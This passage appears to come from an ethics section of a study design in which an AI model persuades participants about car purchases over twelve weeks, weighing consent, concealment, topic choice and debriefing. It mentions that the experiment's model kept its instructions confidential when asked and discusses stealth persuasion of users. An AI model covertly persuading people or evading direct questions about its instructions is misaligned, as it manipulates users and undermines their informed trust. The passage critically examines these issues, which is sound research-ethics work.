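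This kind of consent is weaker than it looks, because participants agree that they might be persuaded and then use the assistant for weeks without knowing when it is happening. In tests with simulated users, the experiment's default model kept its instructions confidential when asked about them. A participant who suspects something and asks may therefore not get a direct answer, which seems harder to justify than not volunteering the information.

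The design with open conversations needs less concealment. Researchers can tell participants in the consent form that the assistant will argue for a position during some weeks, and withhold only the subject and the schedule. Micro-randomised trials of stealth persuasion could not disclose this much, because the persuasion would no longer be hidden. Researchers who run them should have a question that they cannot answer by studying open persuasion, such as whether people notice the assistant is trying to persuade them.

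The choice of topic is also an ethical decision. A persuaded participant might spend tens of thousands on a car, so the study should screen out people about to buy one, check the assistant's claims for accuracy, and measure behaviour by test drives instead of purchases. An election would be a worse choice because the effects would fall on people who had not agreed to take part.

Participants should eventually learn what the assistant argued, hear the other side, and have the chance to withdraw their data. But that explanation would change their attitudes, so it has to wait until after the last rating. Participants therefore live with an opinion that researchers deliberately gave them for the twelve weeks needed to measure φ. A study could shorten that wait by ending early for anyone who reports a major decision about a car, but it would then lose the people whom the assistant may have influenced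 most.
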